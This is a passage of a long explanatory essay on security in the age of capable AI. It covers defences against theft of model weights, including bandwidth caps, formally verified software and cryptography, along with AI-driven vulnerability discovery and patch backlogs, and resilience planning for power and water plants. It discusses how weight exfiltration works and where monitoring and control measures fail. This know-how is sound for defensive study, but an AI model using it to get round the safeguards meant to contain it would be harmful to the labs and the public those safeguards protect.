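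Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves can compress weights far more than defenders had assumed, enough that a theft could take days instead of months. A lab therefore has to set its cap on outgoing data with the compressed size in mind. As a further restriction, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting a message out only if it answers an incoming request, so that malware inside can't start sending data by itself.

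Greenblatt, who says he isn't a security expert, gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply guarantee that nobody steals the weights without physically getting past the data centre's defences. He gave a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence even without a guarantee. Anthropic has used a preliminary version of these limits since May 2025.

A bandwidth cap protects only large files from theft. A 30-kilobyte file, enough for a ten-page description of a training method, passes through a connection of 100 kilobits per second in under three seconds. A cap also doesn't stop an intruder from corrupting the model or using it without copying it out.

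Unlike AI labs, infrastructure operators mostly don't mind if readings leave the plant, but they want to keep hostile commands out. They can enforce this with hardware that physically lets data travel only out of the plant, as long as nobody needs to control it remotely.

### Software with a proof

The argument so far holds only if the software guarding the boundary works. Programmers usually check software by testing it, which shows how it behaves on the inputs they tried. Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification says on every possible input.

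The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which parts of memory. Its developers announced the first complete proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. The work took about 20 person-years, with about 11 spent on the proof itself and the rest on reusable tools.

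Nevo notes that a leading AI lab's codebase can run to billions of lines. At seL4's rate of about half a working day per line, proving just one billion lines would take more than two million person-years. The idea is instead to prove only the small part that keeps the other parts separate, and to accept that some of the others will have flaws.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). In 2013, penetration testers it had hired broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked. The researchers practised on a hobbyist's quadcopter, rewriting about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code (DARPA, 2025), before moving on to the helicopter.

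Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* describes how the team rebuilt it. On the mission computer, seL4 kept two compartments isolated from each other. One held the critical programs, including those that communicated with the ground station and the flight controls. The other held the camera software, which ran on ordinary Linux. The team also proved some properties of the whole system, including that it would reject messages that were malformed or lacked valid authentication.

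The defenders then let the attackers put their own code in the camera compartment, a better start than most real intruders get. According to DARPA, the attackers had six weeks to break out of the compartment and couldn't.

In February 2017 the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Arizona for a test flight. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the safety pilot on board never touched the controls. During the flight, rogue camera software attacked the mission computer, and so did a virus from a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019), the attack disabled or corrupted some subsystems but couldn't affect safe flight. Hackers later tried to break into the quadcopter at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, and again got no further than the camera software, according to Air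 & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

This is strong evidence that a wall inside a computer can hold against skilled people already on the other side of it, but much weaker evidence that it can hold against top states. A team of penetration testers with six weeks falls at or below OC3 on RAND's scale, and these testers didn't bribe a Boeing engineer or tamper with the processor. The project that worked on the two aircraft cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld.

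Most of the cost of a proof is skilled labour, and AI may take over much of that work. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote computer-checked proofs for three of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Proofs suit AI well because a checking program rejects any invalid step, so the author's reliability matters little.

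The evidence for software is thinner. Verified software is probably getting cheaper to produce, but it is too early to call it cheap. People still have to specify what a program should do and repair the proof each time the program changes. In 2025 a team led by Collins Aerospace (2025) finished its first integration of seL4 into a drone's mission software, but the team reused a kernel that already had a proof. Nevo's essay, from about the same time, still lists verification methods that organisations can use without special expertise as something DARPA should develop.

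### Where proofs and ciphers can fail

A proof covers only the properties that engineers specify. Suppose they prove that a pump controller obeys every command with a valid signature and ignores all others. If a bribed operator signs a command that floods a town, the controller will obey it, and the proof will still hold. Using AI to write proofs faster doesn't help if they prove the wrong property.

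Proofs about software also assume that the hardware behaves as its makers describe. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of flaw in most modern processors that let one program work out another's data by timing certain operations. The proofs for seL4 don't rule out leaks through timing. Such leaks are a more serious problem for a lab, whose encryption keys could be exposed, than for a helicopter, which can fly safely even if its processor leaks a little information.

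SL5 also relies heavily on cryptography, both to protect the links between buildings and chips and for the signatures used to check which programs may run. Most of it depends on mathematical problems that are widely believed, but not proven, to be hard. Such beliefs can be wrong. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, an encryption scheme that had reached the fourth round of NIST's search for quantum-resistant methods. They recovered the secret key of its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

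Many of the newer cryptographic schemes rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST published two standards of this kind in August 2024. That April, the cryptographer Yilei Chen had posted a paper describing a fast method for solving some lattice problems on a future quantum computer. About a week later, other researchers found a mistake that meant the method didn't work. AI that is good at mathematics could make working methods of this kind more common.

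A lab building for SL5 should plan for the risk that a mathematical discovery breaks its encryption. Two encryption devices from different makers protect against a mistake by one maker, but if both use the same algorithm, such a discovery would defeat both at once. An attacker who has recorded years of traffic might then be able to read it. Signature checks built into a chip at the factory would also be hard to replace, and the chips for 2028 must be designed well before then. The cap on outgoing data is less exposed to this risk because it limits how many bits leave, whether or not anyone can decrypt them.

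### From draft to building

The draft standard describes what a lab should have. In his essay on SL5 for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Nevo proposes getting there through a national sprint of two to three years under the White House. It would cover hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared services such as threat intelligence. He doubts that anyone will build a highly secure AI data centre without the government's help.

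He would begin with a study of existing sites and then build small prototypes, which could run finished models but not train large ones. Engineers could use the prototypes to test the technology and, in an emergency, to hold a model whose makers discovered only after training how dangerous it was. Full-scale sites would follow. The government would own and run them with companies, much as it runs its national laboratories.

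Nevo estimates that the full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars, but that would also pay for a working AI data centre of a kind that companies build anyway, so it can't fairly be compared with the OC5 attacker's $1 billion budget. His estimate doesn't separate out how much the security adds, which is what a lab would most like to know. It also doesn't account for slower research. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that it was still an open question whether a lab could keep running its models at SL5 at all.

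No finished SL5 site, or test attack on one, is publicly known. The designs RAND has given the US government and the labs had not faced attackers by July 2026. NIST's work is also at an early stage. That month it published a draft study of threats and security gaps, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and asked for comments by late September. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but this is weak evidence about SL5 because no lab was operating at that level.

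For now, Thiergart and colleagues would let a company's own security chief certify that a building meets the requirements, though they ask whether this would give any real assurance. Nevo wants a much harsher test, in which the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every three months. They would use zero-days, break into buildings, deceive staff and start some attacks with an employee's real credentials. This would test an SL5 site realistically before a foreign state attacks it.

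## The case that AI will end up favouring defenders

SL5 would protect a few AI models in a small and very expensive building. Hospitals, power companies and most of an AI lab's own staff will keep using ordinary software, and some people expect AI to make that software much harder to break into. They accept that attackers have had the advantage so far, but they attribute that advantage to the high cost of looking for flaws, which they say AI is reducing.

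### Finding every flaw first

A software maker can search its own code before release, when outsiders can't yet attack it. It needs to find each flaw only once, because one fix protects everybody who installs it. A program also has a finite number of flaws. If AI makes searching easy enough, the maker can find and fix almost all of them, and an attacker who then runs the same AI on the program will find nothing he can use.

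*The zero-days are numbered*, by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues this case most confidently. An earlier Claude model had led to fixes for 22 security flaws in one version of Firefox. In April 2026, after trying an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla released a version with fixes for 271 more.

Mozilla says attackers used to have the advantage because automated tools missed flaws that an expert could find by reading the code. An attacker could pay an expert to spend months looking for a single flaw, while Mozilla would have needed such experts for every part of the browser. Mozilla has so far found no kind of flaw that people can spot and the new model can't, so those months of expert work now give an attacker little advantage. It also hasn't seen the model find anything that an elite researcher couldn't have found, so it doesn't expect stronger models to keep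 turning up new kinds of flaw, and it concludes that "the defects are finite."

Top states would also lose some of the zero-days they spent years stockpiling, since every fix by a software maker may remove one.

Mozilla warns in a footnote that if AI writes so much code that people can no longer understand it, bugs could become more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), agreed that the technology favours defenders, on the large assumption that they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

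### Paddy and Brian

Ross Anderson made the classic argument for attackers having the advantage in 2001, with a short calculation in *Why Information Security is Hard*. In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants a list of informers from a British Army computer, and Brian has to stop him. The computer runs a large product such as Windows 2000, which has a million bugs, and each bug takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find.

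Paddy has a day job and can manage 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours a year. If each flaw takes T hours to find on average and both men search at random, someone who spends H hours finds a share of the flaws equal to

1 − e^(−H/T).

Paddy's chance of finding any given bug is about one in a million, and there are a million bugs, so he can expect to find one. Brian's chance is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%. He does ten thousand times as much work as Paddy and finds 10,000 bugs, but there is a 99% chance that Paddy's isn't among them. Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take about 100 million hours of testing, but his conclusion holds with either figure.

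If only Brian's hours grow, he eventually finds nearly all the bugs. He finds 63% of them with a billion hours, 95% with 3 billion and 99.3% with 5 billion. But AI gives Paddy more hours too, so the table shows what happens in a year when both get the same increase.

| Both sides' hours, compared with 2001 | Share of all bugs Brian finds | Bugs Paddy finds | Paddy's bugs that Brian has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
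| the same | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 100 times | 63% | 100 | 37 |
| 500 times | 99.3% | 500 | 3 |
| 1,000 times | 99.995% | 1,000 | 0.05 |

Paddy does better at first, because his finds grow in proportion to his hours while Brian is still covering only a small part of the code. Paddy's stock of usable bugs peaks when both have about 100 times their original hours. After that Brian starts finding nearly all the bugs, and at about 650 times the original hours Paddy's stock is back to its original size. Anderson's own assumptions therefore support the optimists' view that defenders will have the advantage in the long run, but they also imply a dangerous period first.

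The table overstates how well Brian would do, because it assumes that each bug is fixed as soon as he finds it and that the army installs the fix the same day. Anderson expected Brian to send so many reports that Microsoft would stop reading them.

The calculation also assumes that everyone who is good at finding flaws shares what they find. Anderson pointed out that if an American spy agency found a flaw in Windows 2000, it could report it and protect 250 million Americans, or keep quiet and spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese. The agency would get credit for its successful operations, and would probably never hear of foreign operations that used the same flaw.

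He considered three things that might help the defender. Perhaps only 1% of bugs matter for security, but then Paddy just needs 100 helpers. A single change, such as a new compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs. Or engineers could make the critical part small enough to find every bug in it, which is also the idea behind formal verification.

AI may help defenders rewrite old code in safer programming languages and reduce software's attack surface, meaning the parts an attacker can target. Mozilla already writes some of Firefox in Rust, a language that rules out certain common flaws, but says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of older code. Anthropic used Claude to look for ways to reduce the attack surface of 25 open-source projects, according to *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026). The security researcher Halvar Flake commented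 that reducing the attack surface "is the one thing that reliably works".

### Are flaws sparse or dense?

How soon defenders reach the bottom rows of the table depends on how many flaws there are and how hard they are to find. Schneier asked whether software flaws are sparse or dense. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* gives the example that fixing one of six flaws in a program removes a sixth of the problem, while fixing one of 6,000 makes no noticeable difference.

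HackerOne suggests estimating the number of bugs in code with a method biologists use to estimate how many frogs live in a pond. Two people each catch some frogs and then see how many they both caught. If one catches 41, the other catches 62, and six frogs appear in both catches, the pond holds about 41 × 62 ÷ 6, or 424 frogs. A small overlap suggests that most of the frogs haven't been caught.

Timothée Chauvin, a co-author of a review of the evidence on Mythos, makes a similar argument in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*. He argues that human experts and older tools covered so little of the world's code that attackers and defenders rarely found the same flaws, which favoured attackers. AI can search far more code, and two sides that use the same model will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours defenders. An attacker with a better model than the defender's would regain some of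 the old advantage.

Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier methods together have found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code they examined. If the true figure is 75%, then by Anderson's formula, doubling the total search effort would raise it to 94%. But the formula treats all flaws as equally hard to find, and Chauvin thinks many of those the model found were easy ones in code that nobody had searched before. Schneier (2026) points out in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that nobody knows whether AI will be able to find the subtler flaws.

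Two well-known programs suggest different answers. One is curl, a library for transferring data and among the most heavily checked software in the world. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which Chauvin worked on, reports that a Mythos Preview scan of curl produced one minor flaw and four false alarms. A later Anthropic scanning service sent curl 34 reports. By November, the maintainers had confirmed six, all of low severity, and rejected 19. So a program can have almost no serious flaws left that current AI can find.

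The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, is nowhere near that point. The head of the NCSC said in a speech that the kernel's developers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026 alone (reported by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Many were probably harmless, because the developers label almost any bug that might affect security as a vulnerability, but that is still a lot for software that experts have been reading for 35 years.

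Flaws are probably common in most software and rare in the few programs that people have searched hardest. This supports the optimists' view of the long run, because curl shows that a search can find nearly all of a program's flaws, but most software is still far from that point.

### What AI has found so far

Outside an experiment, nobody knows how many flaws a search has missed. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ran from 2023 to 2025, avoided this problem by planting flaws. For the final, the organisers put 70 into 54 million lines of real code, and the finalists' AI systems had to find and repair them without human help. Between them, the systems found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%), according to DARPA. Some of DARPA's announcements give 86% and 68% because they divide by 63, the number of challenges mentioned in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health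 care*.

A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. Slides in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* show that the systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones. The sample is small, but the failure on C matters because operating systems and much industrial equipment run C code.

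The models have improved a lot since then. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software for flaws before attackers got a similar model. After a month they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

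Epoch AI's review found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at writing exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. It was less clear that the model was much better than earlier ones at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. If so, those flaws had gone unfound mostly because nobody had paid to look for them. That would help defenders, but it would also mean that attackers with older models can find plenty of flaws.

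The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a government trial that cost far less. In weekly sessions over a month, nine public organisations used AI models to search code they had already published. One team built a chain of six AI agents, each checking and challenging the previous one's work, and a person then verified every finding. The organisations reported 407 findings for £13,000 in AI fees, or about £32 each, excluding staff time. They already knew about some of the weaknesses. They fixed all the critical weaknesses and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

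Software makers are also publishing many more fixes. Microsoft's monthly release covered 169 flaws in April 2026, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July, according to WeLiveSecurity (2026). Chauvin puts the number of new flaws in the main public catalogue at 48,000 for 2025. The 2026 total had reached 93,450 by early November.

### From report to repair

In the second part of Glasswing, Anthropic itself searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported what it found to their maintainers. Fixes for these projects have come slowly. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and its public dashboard, which the security mailing list Openwall (2026) quoted. The November figures come from two news reports, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*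 (2026).

| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the AI flagged | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Confirmed patches | 97 | 629 |
| Reports without a confirmed patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a confirmed patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Some maintainers have patched flaws without announcing it, so the true figures are probably better.

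In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck compared all 37,966 findings with the 217 that Anthropic's public ledger showed as fixed by early November, and called the result a "staggering failure". The comparison is unfair because most of the 37,966 were still unchecked and no maintainer had seen them. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and judged 94% of those valid. But VulnCheck also noticed that duplicates in the ledger had risen from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, and it thinks other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If that is right, separate searches have begun to find the same flaws, as the optimists predict, though attackers could be finding them too.

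Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details outsiders need to check its claims.

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious bug, and some asked Anthropic to slow down, much as Anderson expected of Microsoft. The people checking the AI's findings couldn't keep up either. By October they had checked about 6,000 of more than 29,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

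Organisations that search their own code have done much better. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws in time for its next release. Companies using an Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes to their fixing their own code. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The optimists seem to be right that owning the code helps, but it helps only owners who have staff to do the repairs. A power company that depends on a library with one unpaid maintainer benefits little.

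Users still have to install each fix, and many had not installed the one that would have protected them when WannaCry struck. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI can now quickly turn that information into a working exploit. The faster software makers publish fixes, the more their customers have to install. If ten fixes a month matter to a company and it takes 30 days to install each one, it has ten published flaws unpatched on an average day. If AI raises the number of fixes to 50 a month, the company has 50 unpatched, and it would have to install each fix within six days to keep the number at ten.

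Until recently, attackers also lacked the time to exploit most of the flaws available to them. In 2025 the US cyber agency CISA added about 240 entries to its list of flaws that attackers had exploited, while about 4,000 new flaws received the top severity rating. Chauvin expects AI to close most of that gap. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time makers normally have before Anthropic publishes details of a flaw, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on older devices that can't receive fixes, including many that small utilities use.

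### Letting AI act on a live system

Defenders might be able to keep up if AI also installed the fixes and ran the network's defences. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested something close to this in 23 matches between AI teams. In each 15-minute match, both teams had one AI agent to attack and another to defend. The teams received identical computers with security flaws, and each had to protect its own while breaking into the other's.

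The 23 matches gave 46 results for attack and 46 for defence. Defenders patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while attackers gained access in 28.3%, a statistically significant difference. But many defenders disrupted the service they were protecting. They patched a flaw and kept the service fully available in only 23.9% of cases, and in 15.2% they also kept the attacker out for the whole match. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

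Balassone and colleagues see this as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers, but it is weak evidence for either side. The defenders started with full control of their computers, while the attackers had only a network address, and 46 results are too few to show that two rates are equal. Both sides used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, and the agent software's developer took part in the study. The most useful result is probably that fewer than half the defenders who patched something kept their service running properly.

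Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks this is a general problem. In September 2026 he argued that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can" (reported in Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker's AI gets a clear signal of whether an exploit worked, and if it failed, the attacker loses little and can try again. A defender's AI often has no such signal, and it works on systems that people are using, where a bad patch or a wrong firewall rule can shut down a business as thoroughly as an attack would. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, which slows the defence down.

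Chismon recommends that organisations start with low-risk tasks, such as summarising threat reports, and judge each further step by how much it could affect and how easily they could reverse it. He says nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defence safe enough to rely on.

His argument applies much less to software that isn't in use yet. A developer can have AI try a thousand repairs on a test copy, run the old exploit against each, and check that the program still works. This gives the AI nearly as clear a signal as an attacker gets. AI should therefore help defenders first with writing new software, and last in places such as power station control rooms, where operators are reluctant to experiment with patches.

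The NCSC was more hopeful than Chismon in its annual report in November. It said the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own their systems and can monitor and change them, but they would need investment and discipline to use it. The two views are compatible, since Chismon was describing what defenders can do now. Britain is putting £60 million into the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents that will start by detecting and blocking attacks.

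### The next few years

Chauvin expects AI to favour defenders in the long run when it comes to flaws in code, but only after a difficult 2026 and 2027. Anthropic also describes an interim period of new risks, while people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. In a mathematical model from the Cloud Security Alliance, attackers are ahead today, and defenders catch up only if they repair the flaws they find. All three accounts depend on how quickly defenders repair flaws, and the figures from open-source projects are discouraging.

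Chauvin is less hopeful about intrusions into live networks, where AI does the work of a human hacker. He thinks such intrusions may remain a serious problem long after software flaws have become rare. Criminals used to ignore many badly defended organisations because there weren't enough skilled hackers to attack them all, and cheap AI agents remove that protection.

There is little evidence from actual attacks. In September 2026 software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November British officials still saw no rise in exploitation to match the number of new flaws. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws whose discovery it could credit to Anthropic.

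On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using freely available programs that let an AI model run an intrusion, often with a cheap open-weight model. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use one of these programs, Artex. The NCSC gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the rise was, or how much of it came from attackers who would otherwise have attacked with other tools. The programs also generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, so defenders may be noticing a larger share of attacks than before.

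None of the weaknesses in these attacks was new, and the NCSC said ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. They included forgotten access keys, which an AI agent can find in minutes. Software makers can't fix such weaknesses for their customers, however well they search their own code, so each organisation has to look for its own. It can use the same kind of AI to do so.

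## The case for surviving attacks rather than preventing them

Some organisations will leave a forgotten access key active or install a fix a week too late. Many engineers who protect physical plants therefore assume that a determined attacker will get in. They put much of their effort into limiting what the attacker can do next and keeping the plant running.

Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory that works on protecting industrial systems, assumes that if a skilled and determined adversary targets a critical system, the system's network "can and will be penetrated". Government cyber agencies now make similar assumptions in their planning. In May 2026 the US agency CISA launched a programme called CI Fortify. It asks operators to prepare for a crisis in which attackers already have a foothold in the OT network and nobody can trust the internet, the phone lines or outside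 suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. CISA wants operators to be able to run safely in isolation "for weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reports.

The Australian Signals Directorate's programme of the same name, *CI Fortify* (2025), is more specific. Its goals are for operators to be able to cut their vital systems off from all other networks for three months without interrupting critical services, and to rebuild those systems completely from tested offline backups.

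Cutting a plant off from other networks is hard because the plant often depends on the office network. In 2021 criminals broke into the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Fuel shortages lasted a week. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* advises water companies to find and remove such dependencies in advance, and to keep a printed copy of the isolation plan.

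### Starting from the worst outcome

INL's method, Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE), has four phases:

1. List the physical events that would do the most harm, and rank them.
2. Trace the equipment, people and suppliers that each of the worst events depends on.
3. Work out how an attacker could cause the event.
4. Change the plant so that he can't, or so that the event does less damage.

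Most security work starts with the network and asks how someone might get in. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Phase 1 4 Reference Document* (2023) describes a method, Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE), that starts with the damage an attack could do. In the first phase, the team identifies serious outcomes, such as a wrecked turbine, and only later asks which computers could cause them. The team can then ignore thousands of flaws that couldn't lead to serious damage.

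The last phase often changes a machine instead of a program. INL's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* calls such changes "deterministic mitigations." A firewall makes a burst boiler less likely, but a relief valve works whatever the computers are doing, because a spring holds it shut until the pressure gets too high and pushes it open.

Suppose a waterworks treats 10 million litres a day and wants to keep chlorine below 4 milligrams per litre, the US limit for drinking water. That allows

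10,000,000 litres × 4 milligrams = 40 kilograms of chlorine a day.

If the dosing pump is too small to exceed the dose limit while water flows at the normal rate, an attacker who controls every computer in the building still can't exceed it. A hard-wired switch can stop the pump when the flow drops, since the same pump output could then exceed the limit. The drawback is that operators can no longer raise the dose in an emergency.

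A safety system that runs on software gives weaker protection. In 2017 attackers gained access to the digital safety controllers designed to prevent explosions and gas leaks at a Saudi petrochemical plant. The plant shut itself down and nobody was hurt, but the controllers had been exposed because someone had left their physical key switch in the position that allows reprogramming.

These changes are cheapest to make before the plant is built. Virginia Wright, who works on the approach at INL, wants engineers to remove as many weaknesses as possible early in the design, according to Control Global's *Cyber-informed engineering protects proactively*. But some harmful events have no mechanical remedy. A circuit breaker on a power line has to open on command, and it opens whether the command comes from an operator or an attacker.

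### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers opened breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies within half an hour, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Ukraine blamed Russia. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training company SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, counted at least 27 disconnected substations and said the number was probably higher. *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from the US government-backed programme CyOTE, puts the number at over 50.

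The attackers had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. The companies apparently let people connect remotely with only a password, and nobody seems to have been monitoring the control networks for intruders. After cutting the power, the attackers tried to slow the repair by wiping computers and disabling the devices that carry commands to the substations. Without those devices, operators couldn't have closed the breakers from the control room even if their computers had worked.

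Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, and power was back within six hours, according to E&E News. At one company the outage lasted three hours. SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, although the companies were still operating under constraints two months later. The attackers worked for more than half a year to cause a few hours of outages, which is a reason to invest in recovery even if it doesn't keep attackers out.

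A year later, on 17 December 2016, attackers hit a single transmission substation near Kyiv. Part of the city lost power for a little over an hour, until staff switched to manual control. SANS and E-ISAC's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) examines malware that two security companies had linked to the outage, though the grid operator had not confirmed finding it. In 2015 people had operated the breakers remotely, whereas this malware could do so by itself at a set time. Cutting its connection to the attackers wouldn't necessarily have stopped it, so SANS and E-ISAC warned that good network separation was not enough. They also warned that restored power might fail again if defenders missed a copy of the malware.

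Attackers can also target manual recovery. In 2019 Dragos, one of the two companies, argued that the 2016 attackers had also tried to disable relays that protect grid equipment, so that crews hurrying to restore power might damage it. If so, that part of the attack failed.

The journalist Ted Koppel thought a more automated grid would have recovered more slowly than Ukraine's, where engineers restored power by hand. WORLD's *Cyberattack in Ukraine exposes U.S. power grid vulnerabilities* quotes him as saying "we can't do the same thing" in the United States. His claim about the United States is probably too sweeping, because crews can still operate many American breakers on site. The Kyiv substation was also one of its operator's most automated, and it recovered faster than the older substations had, though it was only one site.

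The greater danger is that companies with remote control stop employing people to do the work by hand. Suppose an attacker opens the breakers at 50 substations, and a crew needs an hour to reach and restart each one. Ten crews would finish in five hours. A company that has cut back to two crews would need 25 hours, and one that has removed the manual controls would have to wait for replacement parts. Companies still have a good reason to automate, because after a storm a working remote system can restore power to many customers in minutes.

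In 2016 SANS and E-ISAC advised companies to arrange help from their neighbours. That works when an attacker hits three companies, but if AI lets an attacker hit thirty at once, the neighbours will have no crews to spare.

### How many plants could run by hand

In 2026 SANS asked 696 industrial security practitioners whether their critical processes could keep running safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours. 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

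These answers don't mean that 85% of plants would stop. The Ukrainian crews restored power within six hours, and some of the partially capable plants could probably do the same. But 48 hours isn't a demanding test. SANS found that ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, disabled a facility or system for eight to 30 days in 31% of reported ransomware incidents and for one to three months in another 11%. The Australian goal of three months would cover nearly all of these incidents.

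An earlier SANS survey looks more encouraging. In 2023, 56% of respondents said they had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during an incident. Both results could be right, since some of these plans may work for an afternoon but not for a week.

SANS also surveyed security executives in 2026, and all who answered expected production to continue if attackers took over the company's whole office network. Most expected to rely on manual controls for a time. The survey doesn't establish that the executives are overconfident, because, as Hinton (2026) points out in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, SANS asked the two groups different questions and didn't say how many executives replied. Seven security vendors sponsored the research. A better reason to doubt the executives is that plant managers and frontline operators, who would have to run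 the plant by hand, are required to attend only 58% of their incident drills.

Practice seems to help. Among organisations that test their plans every year and include control systems in their recovery planning, 46% expect to get their most critical facility running again within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are estimates, and Hinton cites a finding by the data company Cohesity that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned.

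John Strand, who owns a security testing company, agrees with the advice on resilience but says the industry needed it 15 or 20 years ago. Operators can't cut some old systems off from other networks "without creating serious operational problems", he says in The IT Nerd (2026), *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts that operators may struggle at first, and that staff will have to handle manually much of what computers now pass between networks. Three months of manual work may be unrealistic for a utility with few staff.

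### Stolen models and damaged ones

Resilience works against disruption because the harm grows with time. A six-hour blackout is an inconvenience for most people, but a six-day blackout in winter can kill, so a company reduces the harm by restoring service sooner. Restoring from a backup doesn't undo a theft, because the thief still has a copy. A lab can still plan for intruders getting in, but to protect its model weights it has to catch them, or slow the copying, before the file leaves its network.

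A lab does get something from delay, because a stolen model loses value. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for the same performance about every eight months, matching a model that cost $200 million to train would cost, two years later,

$200 million × (1/2)^(24/8) = $25 million,

even if chips get no cheaper. A thief whom the defenders hold off for two years therefore saves himself $25 million instead of $200 million. Even if he wants to do harm rather than save money, the delay gives everyone else time to prepare, for instance by fixing the software flaws that the model can find.

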